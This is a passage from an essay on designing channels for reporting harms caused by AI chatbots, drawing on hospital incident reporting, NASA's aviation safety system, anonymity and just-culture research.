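The Japanese survey also suggests that reporting makes doctors more doubtful about its value. Among doctors who had reported in the past year, 8.3% said that reporting would bring no improvement, compared with 5.2% of those who had not reported, and 12.6% said that they got no feedback, compared with 7.4%. The differences are modest, and Kurihara and colleagues surveyed each doctor only once, so they could not tell whether the disappointed doctors later stopped reporting.

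A channel can at least make repeat reports quick. If the woman's chatbot gives her the same dangerous advice again, she could open her earlier report and press a "this happened again" button to add the date and the new conversation. The security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted worried that near-identical reports would overwhelm a channel, and suggested using software to detect them. The same software could match a new report to a fault already on file, so that the reporter only has to describe what was different this time.

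### A short form or a usable report

The people who receive reports want more detail than reporters want to give. AI companies told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault, they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it and the person's location. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

*The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* found that for 52.8% of reported drug-reaction pairs, nobody could work out how long after starting the drug the reaction began. Without that interval, an analyst can't judge whether the drug was to blame. A staff member at the Taipei hospital who tried to speed up reporting ended up submitting incomplete and inaccurate information. *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines* describes South African hospitals where staff called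 the incident form long and complicated, yet some found it had too little room for their answers and attached an extra page.

The right length for a reporting form depends on how many people finish it and how many of their reports someone can act on.

| Form | Reports received | Share with enough detail | Usable reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| Long | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| Short, with details filled in automatically | 100 | 60% | 60 |

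The long form does better than the plain short one even though it loses 60 of the 100 reporters. It would do worse only if it kept 31 or fewer. The last column also doesn't show that 75 people fill in the short form without anything coming of their reports, and somebody has to read them all. Adding details automatically does better than either form in this example because it provides more information without adding work. In a real AI channel, the size of this advantage would depend on how many of the missing details the company already has.

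### What the channel can fill in by itself

A reporting button inside a chatbot can draw on the company's own records, much as the Taipei form draws on patients' records.

| Detail | Who can supply it | In the warfarin case |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | The product | She probably doesn't know them |
| Time of the answer | The product | Five days before she reached the emergency department |
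| Access route, such as an app, a website or another company's product | The product | She used the chatbot directly |
| What the user and the chatbot wrote | The product, with her consent | Her mention of warfarin and the later advice |
| What the person did next | Only the reporter | She took the ibuprofen |
| The harm and when it began | Only the reporter, or her doctors | A stomach bleed |
| Whether she has told anyone else | Only the reporter | She may have told her doctor |

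This division suits what people can remember. The date the reaction began was missing from only 5.2% of the South African drug reports, while the date the patient started the drug was missing from 52.6%. People noticed the harm but had often forgotten, or could not look up, when they first took the drug. A chatbot user is likewise likely to remember when she went to hospital but not when she got the advice, which the company's records can show exactly.

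The transcript needs more care, because sending only the message she reports would protect her privacy but hide the fault. Advice to take ibuprofen for a sore knee looks harmless unless the reader also sees that she takes warfarin. The channel could show her the conversation, suggest passages that seem relevant, and let her change the selection before she agrees to send it.

A channel outside the product has no access to any of this. FLARE-AI has an optional field for a session identifier, a code that lets a company locate the conversation in its records, but few users would know where to find one. Several developers asked Longpre and colleagues for a way to generate a link automatically. A chatbot could offer such a link for the user to paste into any outside form. For the Australian patient whose doctor used an AI scribe, the clinic would have to supply the details.

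Some questions are better left out. FLARE-AI asks what might have caused a flaw, such as the model's training data or the hidden instructions a company gives it, but several academics pointed out that an outsider often can't know this.

### Help with the rest of the report

Software can also help people report what only they know. At Singapore General Hospital, nursing supervisors who investigate falls and medication errors can dictate their findings, and an AI system turns them into a structured draft. The draft marks important gaps, and the supervisor has to check the text and fill them in before submitting it. In August 2026, *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, by Teo, Huang and colleagues, compared 75 of these reports with 75 that supervisors had written in the usual way the year before.

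The assisted reports were no longer than the others but were more complete, averaging 13.61 out of 18 on a nine-item checklist, compared with 11.81. Most of the gain was in explaining why the incident happened and what staff did about it. Descriptions of the event itself hardly improved because they were already nearly complete, at 1.86 points out of 2. If chatbot users are like these supervisors, they need less help describing what happened than explaining it, and often only the company can find out the explanation.

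Supervisors chose whether to use the system, and only about 40% of eligible reports were recorded as using it, so more careful writers may have been more likely to use it. Teo and colleagues also based their checklist on the same international guidance as the system's prompts, which may have favoured the assisted reports. They could not check the drafts against what supervisors had said, because the system kept no recordings. They also did not measure whether the system saved time or brought in more reports.

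SAFE-Nurse, a similar system from Indonesia, is for the nurses who make the first report. It turns speech into text, suggests a category and checks whether the sequence of events is complete. So far Putri, Rachmawaty and Jafar (2026), in *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)*, have only asked 6 experts whether it is relevant and 17 staff whether it is clear, and nearly all said yes. An American programme, *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, instead trains nurses to write more informative reports.

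### Asking for more later

A channel can leave some questions until later. The woman could start by saying what happened, what harm followed, whether the channel may have the relevant part of the conversation and how to reach her. If the report looks serious, someone could then ask a few questions about her case, such as how much ibuprofen she took and whether a doctor had confirmed the cause. People with less serious reports would never see those questions. The Taipei hospital did something similar when it limited written reviews to the most serious events.

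The channel should collect the dates and the transcript with the first report, because memories fade and the reporter may delete the conversation. It can ask for other details later only if it has a way to reach the reporter, which is harder if she wants to remain anonymous. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will need to go back to reporters, because no single form can collect everything that every recipient might want.

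The number of people who would answer follow-up questions is unknown, but even a moderate response could help. In the invented example, the short form with automatic details leaves 40 of its 100 reports incomplete. If half of those reporters made their reports usable by answering one or two more questions, the channel would have 80 usable reports instead of 60.

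## Anonymous and confidential reporting

Any means of sending a reporter follow-up questions may also reveal who she is. Some people don't mind that, but others will report only if nobody can connect them with what they wrote. Fear of exposure is part of R in the inequality, so hiding reporters' identities may bring in reports that a shorter form would not, though it can also make those reports harder to check and answer.

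### Four ways to handle a name

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, classify reporting systems as open, confidential or anonymous, depending on who has access to the reporter's identity. A channel can also use a fourth design, keeping the reporter's name for a while and then destroying it.

If the woman with the stomach bleed files a named report, everyone who handles it can see who she is and write to her. In a confidential channel, an intake officer stores her name separately and gives the investigators a numbered copy without her name. The officer passes their questions to her and later tells her the outcome. Her privacy depends on the officer keeping her name secret, and a leak or a court order could still expose her.

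A channel that removes identity after follow-up first records the reporter's name and contact details. An officer deletes them once the investigators have what they need from her. This prevents anyone from leaking her name later, but also from writing to her about the outcome. In an anonymous channel, the reporter never gives her name, and she sees the recipient's questions only if she checks back for them.

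| Design | Who can link the report to her | Can the recipient ask questions? | Can she get an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Everyone who handles the report | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential | The few people who hold her name | Yes, through them | Yes, through them |
| Identity removed after follow-up | Intake staff, until they delete her name | Yes, until then | Personally until then, and afterwards only through something published |
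| Anonymous | Nobody, unless the contents give her away | Only if she returns to the channel | Only if she returns to the channel |

Users can easily mistake confidential reporting for anonymous reporting. Reports on Reddit, for example, may feel anonymous but are confidential. The volunteers who moderate a community can't see who reported a post, but the company's administrators can, according to *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I’ve Sent?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

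### How NASA removes a reporter's name

For 50 years, the US space agency NASA has run a reporting channel that removes reporters' identities after follow-up. The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash in December 1974, when the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026).

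The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted to collect such reports. It recognised that pilots would hesitate to confess to an agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA to run the system as a third party, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The FAA pays for the system.

Suppose a pilot strays from her assigned altitude by mistake and reports it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. She files the report online or by post, with her name and address on a strip at the top, and NASA stamps it with the date and time. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs fixing, they can alert the organisation responsible without naming her. If something is unclear, an analyst may phone her.

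After the analysis, NASA sends the strip back to her and removes her name, her address and the stamp from its records. Reports that the analysts select for detailed study go into a public database without identifying details, and NASA destroys the originals.

The returned strip also protects her from penalties. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

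- She broke the rule by accident.
- The event did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned of it or should have.

The reporter keeps the stamped strip as proof that she reported. She needs to show it only if the FAA pursues her, so the protection works without NASA keeping a list of people who reported.

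Under an older edition of the rules, FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached, so the full promise covers only close calls and lesser mistakes. A channel for AI harms that copied this rule would exclude the woman with the stomach bleed, because her report is about an injury. She also broke no rule, so a waiver of penalties would give her no reason to report.

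Pilots and other aviation workers use the system heavily. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, and by April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million. NASA put the usual intake at over 10,000 reports a month, although February's total was 8,846, of which pilots sent 69%. The business aviation association NBAA (2012) reported that the programme's director, Linda Connell, said it had never violated a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports.

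These numbers show that a channel can question reporters, delete their names and still handle a large volume of reports. It's unclear how much of the reporting is due to confidentiality, because a pilot who files also gets protection from a fine or suspension. In 2023, NASA sent out an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it. NASA can't write to tell a reporter about a result like this once it has deleted their details, so it relies on its public database and a monthly newsletter.

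### Whether anonymity brings in more reports

Hospital staff often say they want their identities protected. In the review by Archer and colleagues, 16 of the 75 mentions of features of the reporting process that encouraged people to report were of anonymity or confidentiality, about as many as for simpler reporting (15). The review counts the two together, so it doesn't show whether staff would accept confidentiality without anonymity.

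For *Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting*, Turyahabwe, Mwesigwa and colleagues (2020) surveyed 158 health workers at a Ugandan regional hospital that had no formal reporting structure. Of these, 81% agreed that the administration's failure to keep reporters' identities confidential was a barrier, including 22.2% who strongly agreed.

Turyahabwe and colleagues found no significant association between the barriers and reporting (p = 0.669), but this result can't show whether staff who worry about confidentiality report less. The p-value comes from Bartlett's test, which in this kind of analysis checks whether the answers to different questions are correlated with one another.

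Comparisons of actual reports are rarer. *Evaluation of an anonymous system to report medical errors in pediatric inpatients* (2007) compared ordinary incident reports with those from an anonymous electronic system that two units of a large children's hospital used for three months. The rate of reported errors was 1.54 times as high in the anonymous system. Near misses made up 25.2% of the errors in the anonymous reports and 12.6% in the ordinary ones. People may be more willing to report a mistake that nobody else noticed if they can do so anonymously.

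The higher rate under anonymous reporting seems to depend on leaving out mislabelled laboratory specimens, which made up 33.8% of the ordinary reports. Without them, the ordinary rate was 1.56 errors per 100 patient-days. If the ratio of 1.54 uses that figure, as it seems to, the anonymous rate was about 2.4, and including the specimens would raise the ordinary rate to about the same level. The hospital also trained staff when it introduced the anonymous system, so even the increase in near misses may not be due to anonymity alone.

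A children's practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, had a much larger rise in error reports. According to *Anonymous, non-punitive error reporting can boost reporting frequency* in Becker's ASC Review, staff reported 216 errors in two and a half years, or about 86 a year, compared with 5 in the year before. But the practice had also promised not to punish anyone and set up a team to analyse errors and recommend changes. Anonymity, the promise or the team could each have persuaded people to report.

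Easier reporting can also produce such a rise. *Improving error reporting at the ICU* describes a Dutch intensive care unit where reports rose from fewer than 100 in 2009 to more than 600 in 2014. The unit credits a simpler system and a change of culture, and says a button in the patient's electronic record helped most.

Anonymity may improve how people feel about discussing errors more than it improves the results of the discussion. *The Impact of Anonymity in Emergency Medicine Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* surveyed 1,002 trainee doctors about the meetings at which hospitals review cases that went wrong. Trainees whose programmes presented cases anonymously were more likely to call the meetings non-punitive, but the survey found no other significant differences. The meetings covered cases that were already known, so the result provides little evidence about whether people would report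 new ones.

There is less evidence on whether anonymous reports are less useful. *Development and implementation of a radiation therapy incident learning system* describes a radiotherapy reporting system whose designers refused to allow them, because an investigator who needed more detail would not know whom to ask. The designers also thought that offering anonymity might make staff suspect that the hospital punished people who reported. Both arguments are plausible, but neither rests on a comparison of reports. They chose confidentiality instead and promised not to use reports to punish anyone.

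Whether a hospital promises anonymity or confidentiality, staff have to believe the promise. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, 34% of the 872 nurses surveyed were only slightly confident or not at all confident that their answers to that survey were anonymous. A channel that promises anonymity may still lose many people who assume they can be traced.

Taken together, the hospital studies make it likely that anonymity brings in some reports, especially of near misses, but none of them separates its effect from those of training, easier forms or a promise not to punish.

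### What a chat transcript gives away

A chatbot conversation often contains enough detail to identify the person who wrote it, even with the name removed. Suppose the woman with the stomach bleed lives in a city of 200,000 and mentions in the chat that she is in her sixties and used to teach. Using invented but reasonable numbers, say the city has 12,500 women in their sixties. If one in 50 of them takes warfarin, 250 remain, and if one in 25 of those used to teach, 10 remain. Probably only one of the 10 went to hospital with a stomach bleed that week. A neighbour or former colleague who read the transcript could work out who she is.

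The channel can remove her city and her old job without weakening the report, because neither helps explain the fault. It can change the date of the hospital visit to "five days after the advice", which hides the week but keeps the interval that an analyst needs. The warfarin and the bleed have to stay, because the report can't describe the harm without them.

The company that runs the chatbot could identify her far more easily, because a report sent from inside the product is tied to her account. To make this harder, the company could store the report under a random number, let only a few staff see which account it came from, and delete that link after follow-up, as NASA does. But NASA also destroys the original report, while a chatbot company may still have the conversation in her chat history. Anyone with access to both the report and users' chat histories could search the histories for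 a sentence from the report and find her account.

Even an outside channel that allows anonymity doesn't entirely solve this. If it forwards the full transcript, the company has the text it needs for the same search. The channel could instead send only a summary or a reconstructed version of the conversation, but the company might then be unable to reproduce the fault.

### How users weigh evidence against privacy

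People who use encrypted messaging apps already face a similar choice. The company can't read their messages, so to report abuse they have to hand over part of a private conversation. Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 users of such apps. The users arranged cards to show who they thought would see a report, then decided what they would share in imagined cases of harassment. In each case, the user had revealed something personal and then received abuse about it.

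The participants wanted to share just enough for a moderator to make a sound decision. They would share more if the report was anonymised or they trusted the company, and in some cases they thought reporting meant giving up too much privacy for too little gain. In terms of the inequality, a user may accept a high R if she expects the report to work. Users will therefore also be less willing to share transcripts with a channel that seldom acts on reports.

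They also cared about who would read the report. They trusted the company's moderators more with private information because those moderators seemed distant and professional. Moderators from their own community would have more time and know more of the background, but users might also meet them again. A chatbot user might likewise rather report to a stranger at the company than to a local clinic that knows her, though no one in the study was reporting an AI system.

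Wang and colleagues chose the 16 participants partly for their concerns about privacy, and the harassment was imaginary, so most users probably think less about what a report reveals. Still, apps differ a great deal in what a report shares. WhatsApp forwards the last five messages, Facebook Messenger forwards 30, and Signal doesn't show its moderators the content of the reported message. A report limited to a small, fixed number of messages would probably leave out the woman's mention of warfarin.

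### Answering someone without a name

A case number and a passphrase let a channel answer an anonymous reporter. She submits her report on a page that asks for no account or contact details. The page then displays a case number and a passphrase, such as six random words, with an instruction to write them down. The channel keeps only a scrambled version of the passphrase, which is enough to check it when she types it in. An investigator attaches a question to the case, such as how much ibuprofen she took. When she returns and enters both the number and the passphrase, she can read the question, reply, and later see what the company did.

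The passphrase stops strangers from opening her case by guessing. If the page picks six words from a list of 7,776, there are about 2 × 10²³ possible combinations. The passphrase doesn't hide her computer's network address, which could lead back to her, so stricter channels also require software such as Tor, which conceals where a visitor is connecting from. But Whistleblower Aid, an organisation that takes anonymous messages through a system called SecureDrop, warns that the system will not protect people who are already under surveillance or whose computers have already been hacked.

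The channel can't notify an anonymous reporter when it answers, so she has to remember to check. If she loses the passphrase or never returns, she won't see the answer, and it will seem to her that no one replied. The page could reduce this risk by giving her a date to check back. It could also let her leave an email address for notifications, as long as it explains that this makes the report confidential instead of anonymous.

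Anonymity also makes it harder to count how many people have reported a problem. Forty anonymous reports of the same bad answer could come from forty users or from one. Staff who can see which account sent each report can tell these cases apart, and NASA's analysts can merge reports of the same event into one record before the public sees it. Case numbers prevent some accidental duplicates, because a reporter can add to her case instead of starting another, but they don't stop someone who wants to inflate the total.

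Anonymity also makes false reports harder to deter, because the recipient can't warn or block the sender. Wang and colleagues describe how groups silence people online by reporting their posts in large numbers, and how people can use anonymous reports to harass Reddit moderators with little risk to themselves. How often this would happen on an AI reporting channel is unknown.

An AI company can partly check an anonymous report by putting the reported questions to the same version of its chatbot and seeing whether it gives the same dangerous answer. A hospital can't repeat a night on the ward to check an anonymous nurse's account. Staff at the AI company would have to run the test several times, because a chatbot's replies vary and one safe answer proves little. These tests also can't confirm that anyone was injured.

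Cryptography could let an outside reporting channel check that a transcript is genuine without asking the company whose conversation it came from. Some encrypted messaging systems let moderators verify that the accused person sent a reported message. A chatbot company could similarly add a digital signature to each answer for the channel to check. A signature on one answer would not prove that the rest of the transcript was genuine, so the company would also have to sign the user's earlier messages.

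### New York's portal for AI workers

For someone who works at an AI company, being identified as the source of a report could have far worse consequences than embarrassment. In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. Her appeal did not name any company. Workers can use the portal confidentially or anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

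The portal appears to be the one the office opened in October 2019, which lets witnesses exchange messages with the office anonymously (Orrick, *New York launches online whistleblower submission system*, 2019). At its launch, reporters had to install Tor and received a unique code for later messages (Lowenstein Sandler, *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*). An engineer who could lose her career might go to that trouble, but few people would do so to report bad advice about painkillers.

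Even if an employee uses Tor, the contents of her report can identify her. If only five people knew that the company had skipped a safety test, a report that mentions it narrows her employer's search to those five. The office receiving the report may need that detail to investigate. Two-way contact helps because she can begin with an outline, ask how the office would use the rest, and then decide how much to reveal.

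The portal also differs from NASA's system in who receives the reports. The FAA chose NASA to receive reports because NASA could not punish anyone, while New York's attorney general can sue. That power appeals to a worker who wants the state to stop her employer, but a worker who made a dangerous mistake herself may prefer to tell someone with less power.

California's law on the most advanced AI, in force since the start of 2026, requires certain developers to give workers an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that the law leaves out most people who work at AI companies and protects only reports of catastrophic risk.

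New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will add a channel for reporting "critical safety incidents" that the public can also use. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model, but IRMI doesn't list a name as a requirement. A form with only those fields could take anonymous reports, but the state couldn't reply to them unless it added a case code or a space for contact details.

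## Blame and the fear of consequences

Anonymity protects a reporter only while her name stays hidden. People who sign their reports, or whose stories identify them, also need to know what will happen to them. In a blame culture, people expect the recipient of a report to use it to find and punish someone, perhaps the reporter.

### How one punishment silences many people

Suppose a nurse reports that she gave a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug because she typed 50 instead of 5.0 into an infusion pump. She can't describe the event without describing her own part in it. Her manager could conclude that she made a typing error or that the pump accepts dangerous doses without an alert. Blaming the nurse is quicker, because a written warning closes the case, while changing the pumps takes money and another department's agreement. Her colleagues hear about the warning, and the next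 one to mistype a dose has a good reason to correct it without reporting it.

Punishing someone for a report can therefore do more damage than leaving the report unanswered. Punishment raises R, the expected harm from exposure or blame, for everyone who hears about it, while an unanswered report lowers p, the expected chance of a change, only for the person who sent it.

In 1998, a Boeing 767 had to abandon its take-off in poor visibility at Schiphol airport because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. A criminal prosecution followed, and three Dutch air traffic controllers were found partly to blame but received no punishment. Even so, controllers' reports of incidents fell by half, the journalist Julian Moxon wrote in *Flight International*.

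Staff can also disagree about whether they work in a blame culture. *Learning in radiation oncology* describes a cancer service where 92% of staff said in 2021 that their department had a no-blame culture, but 23% had seen or personally suffered negative action because of a report. The review by Louch and colleagues includes an English mental health trust where many staff in focus groups believed reports existed mainly to establish who was to blame. Ambulance staff in the same review said fear of punishment had been common but had since declined.

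### What hospital staff say they fear

Two surveys asked staff about many of the same barriers to reporting. *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting* (Bany Hamdan, Javison and Alharbi, 2023) surveyed staff at a cancer centre in Riyadh in 2019 with an anonymous online questionnaire, which 211 of the 250 eligible people completed. *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses* (Oweidat, Al-Mugheed and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 308 nurses at 15 hospitals in Jordan between November 2019 and July 2020. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed with each statement.

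| Statement | Riyadh cancer staff | Nurses in Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| I don't want to get into trouble | 60.7% | 50.6% |
| I am worried about legal action | 59.2% | 47.5% |
| I am worried about disciplinary action | 49.3% | 59.6% |
| My colleagues may be unsupportive | 39.8% | 46.6% |
| They could trace me even if I gave no details | 28.4% | 45.9% |
| I forget to report when I am busy | 30.8% | 53.6% |
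| I never get feedback | 33.6% | 48.1% |

In Riyadh, worries about trouble and legal action were nearly twice as common as forgetting or a lack of feedback. The Jordanian nurses agreed with most of the statements at similar rates, and fear of discipline was only six points ahead of forgetting. Fear was common in both places, but it was not clearly the main obstacle for the Jordanian nurses.

Among the Jordanian nurses, 52.5% thought they should always report it when a patient received the wrong treatment, but only 26.2% said they always did. Fear could explain some of that gap, and so could forgetting. Neither survey showed whether the people who were most afraid also reported the least.

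About 25% of the Riyadh staff agreed that colleagues blame someone who makes an error, while 48.3% worried about being unfairly blamed for an event. The second question is broader, since blame can also come from managers, courts or families. When asked what would improve reporting, 97 of the 139 nurses chose less blame for people who report, making it the least chosen of eleven options. The most chosen was clear guidelines on what to report, with 114. Perhaps the nurses doubted that a hospital could reduce blame, whereas they could check whether it had issued guidelines.

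Fear also depends on rank. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* (Anderson, Stephens and colleagues, 2024) reports a September 2022 survey of surgeons at the University of Kentucky, both residents (doctors in training) and the attending physicians who supervise them. Two thirds of each group said a report feels as if it is about the person and not the problem. But 16 of the 24 attending physicians thought people in authority were open to safety concerns, compared with 3 of the 15 residents. Nine residents disagreed that staff feel comfortable speaking up when someone senior does something unsafe.

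Only 39 of the 116 surgeons invited took part, so the percentages are rough. The difference between the groups still matters because attending physicians are more likely to run a department and judge whether it has a problem with blame. If they rely on their own experience, they may miss the fear among the people below them.

### Just culture as a decision procedure

A just culture is a policy that does not punish honest mistakes but holds people responsible for reckless or deliberate acts. To apply it, a manager has to decide what kind of act a report describes. *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture* (Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) sorts such acts into three categories, which the nurse and her infusion pump can illustrate.

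| Category | What the nurse did | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | She typed 50 instead of 5.0 and misread the display when she checked it | Support her and fix the pump |
| Risky habit | She skipped the check by a second nurse, because the ward was busy and nobody bothered with it | Coach her and find out why the ward skips the check |
| Recklessness | The pump warned her that the dose could kill, and she overrode the warning to finish her shift sooner | Consider discipline |

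The manager first establishes what the nurse did and whether she meant any harm. If she meant none, the manager asks whether she skipped a safeguard and, if so, whether she recognised the danger and ignored it without good reason. The manager's response depends on the quality of her choice, not on how badly the patient was hurt, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2011). A typing error that kills a patient is still an honest mistake, and overriding the warning is reckless even if the patient is unharmed.

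A bad outcome makes the act that caused it look worse. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* lists this hindsight bias among the barriers to just culture, along with disagreement between professions about what behaviour is acceptable.

Lorenzo and colleagues tested how consistently people sort cases by showing short animated incidents to 449 people in Spain, including health workers, managers, journalists and patients' representatives. The participants chose the same category as the researchers 48.4% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. Agreement was higher for recklessness, at 67.4%. The researchers' answers were not an independent standard. The study also excluded people who had served on just culture committees, so trained managers might agree more often. But the participants had an easier task than managers do, because they could watch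 what happened and no patient in the videos died.

A nurse deciding whether to report has to predict how her manager will classify her behavior. If she thinks the manager could mistake a slip for a risky habit, or a risky habit for recklessness, the policy won't reassure her much.

### Whether just culture brings in more reports

Hospitals have widely adopted just culture without much evidence that it increases reporting. Murray et al. (2023) reviewed the research and found little evidence of any kind. *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (Edwards, 2018) found that most of the 270 US hospitals that answered a survey had adopted it. These hospitals reported no improvement in whether staff could expect a non-punitive response to errors, and their quality ratings were no better than those of other hospitals.

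One explanation is that hospitals adopted the policy without changing what managers do. Senior health leaders interviewed for *Investigating the investigations* supported just culture in principle but said that legal risk, hierarchy and lack of resources often hindered it.

A training programme in Cairo had much better results, though the evidence for them is weak. Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *From blame to learning*, gave 70 head nurses eight sessions on just culture over a month and surveyed 400 staff nurses before and after. On a scale from 1 (never) to 3 (always), the staff nurses' average rating of how often they reported errors rose from 1.45 to 2.30. Their scores for staying silent out of fear also fell sharply. But the study had no comparison group and did not count actual reports. The nurses may also have felt they should say they reported more, because their managers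 had just attended a course on reporting.

More recent research mostly leaves open whether supportive treatment leads staff to report more incidents. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of staff who had been involved in incidents. Staff in supportive, non-punitive organisations generally suffered less distress, but none of the studies followed staff over time to see whether they also reported more incidents.

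The best evidence comes from Danish aviation. In 1997, freedom of information rules forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*. In August 2001 a new law required people to report safety problems, banned the authorities from disclosing reports, and prevented anyone from being prosecuted on the basis of their own report. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says that reports about flight operations then rose by more than 75%.

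Part of that increase may have been a recovery. If reports were still at half their 1996 level when the law took effect, a 75% rise would have brought them to only about 88% of that level. The law also introduced protection from prosecution, a duty to report and a promise of secrecy together, so the increase doesn't show how much the protection achieved on its own. Dekker and Laursen write that every system that switched to confidential reporting received far more reports, but they too discuss confidentiality together with freedom from punishment.

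The Danish system covered only events that had not led to an accident or a serious incident. It therefore shows that people will report close calls when they are promised protection, but not that they will report harm they helped to cause.

### Whether it protects people who should answer for harm

Patients and families may object that just culture lets people escape responsibility. If an overdose kills a woman's father, the hospital may tell her that the nurse made an honest mistake and won't be fired. The daughter may reasonably want someone to answer for his death, and the hospital has an interest in calling its own failures honest mistakes.

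Supporters reply that the policy never covered people who intend harm. *Out of this world*, an article on what surgeons can learn from NASA, gives the British examples of Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered patients, and Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon. According to the article, such cases are rare, while as many as 1 in 20 hospital admissions involves an unintended error. A hospital that punished everyone to catch the few would lose reports about far more common dangers.

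That reply works well for murderers but less well for risky habits, where it is hardest to judge how responsible someone is. A hospital could excuse a surgeon who routinely skips a check by calling the habit normal. It could also be too harsh. *Restorative Just Culture* criticises the step-by-step procedures that hospitals use to decide who is culpable, because they typically end in warnings and suspensions. Both complaints can be right, since different hospitals can apply the same categories leniently or punitively.

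Danish law is a possible model for protecting reporters without protecting everyone involved. It stops prosecutors from using a person's report against them, but its wording doesn't rule out a case based on other evidence. The daughter could still use medical records and witnesses to seek compensation or ask a regulator to investigate. The hospital would also owe her an explanation of what happened, whatever it decided about the nurse.

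### Who fears blame when AI causes harm

A hospital has to judge its nurses because it employs them and they will treat other patients, but an AI company has no comparable reason to judge a user who asked an unclear question. People who report AI harms can still have a lot to lose, depending on what a report reveals about them and who could use that information.

Users may not report a harm if they think their own prompt was at fault. The woman with the stomach bleed did not mention warfarin again when she asked about her knee. A friend might tell her she should have reminded the chatbot. If she agrees, she may decide she has nothing to report. Eom and colleagues found that some users of AI companions already treat harm as theirs to manage.

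What a chatbot writes after a mistake can also affect whom users blame. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people preferred explanatory or empathic chatbot apologies to formulaic ones, partly because the first two kinds seemed to accept responsibility. It cites earlier research on robots, which found that an apology preserved trust better when the robot accepted responsibility than when it shifted the blame.

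*Chatbot apologies* (2025) shows that chatbots apologise readily when a user tells them they were wrong. But after complaining to the chatbot and receiving an apology, the woman might believe she has reported the fault, although nobody at the company has heard about it. A chatbot that apologises for a harmful answer could link to the reporting form and explain that the conversation is not a report.

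Reporting an AI's mistake can require workers to admit that they hid their AI use or did not check the output. Suppose a doctor signs an AI scribe's note without reading it, and the note wrongly says that the patient takes illegal drugs. To report the mistake, she has to admit that she did not check the note. Skipping this check would probably count as a risky habit in the just culture categories, and if many doctors sign notes without reading them, the scribe's maker badly needs to know.

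A worker who used a chatbot against her employer's rules would have to admit breaking them when she reports its error. She could instead correct the error without mentioning the chatbot, and any record would then show a human mistake. A promise from the AI company would not stop her employer from punishing her, so she needs the reporting channel to keep her name and workplace out of anything it passes on.

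Some users may not report a harm because they fear losing their accounts. Someone who asks a chatbot about mixing illegal drugs and gets dangerous advice may have broken the company's rules by asking. If he reports the answer, he also draws attention to his question. The company may already have the conversation, but a report makes it more likely that an employee will read it. If he loses the account, he could lose years of saved conversations or a tool he needs for work. Someone attached to an AI companion could lose the companion.

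A researcher who reports a flaw may face legal risk. To show that someone can trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, she has to trick it herself. That may breach the company's terms, and her report records in detail how she did it. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith and follow set conditions, which might include avoiding other people's data and reporting the flaw promptly.

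One company's safe harbour binds only that company. A researcher who finds a flaw in a dozen companies' products would need a promise from each, and none of those promises could stop a public prosecutor. The Danish law gave broader protection because it limited what prosecutors could do.

Someone who finds an AI-generated image of child sexual abuse may want to save it as proof, even though having it may be a crime. No company can promise immunity from criminal law, so it is safest never to ask the reporter to keep or send the image. A user could flag the conversation inside the product and let the company find the image in its own records. An outside channel could direct the user straight to the authorities, as FLARE-AI does.

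### Rules for a public channel

The form can ask about the system instead of asking the reporter to defend herself.

| Question that looks for the reporter's mistake | Question about the system |
|---|---|
| What did you ask it to do? | What did the system write or do? |
| Did you check the answer? | What happened after the answer? |
| Why did you rely on it? | Did anything warn you that the answer might be wrong? |
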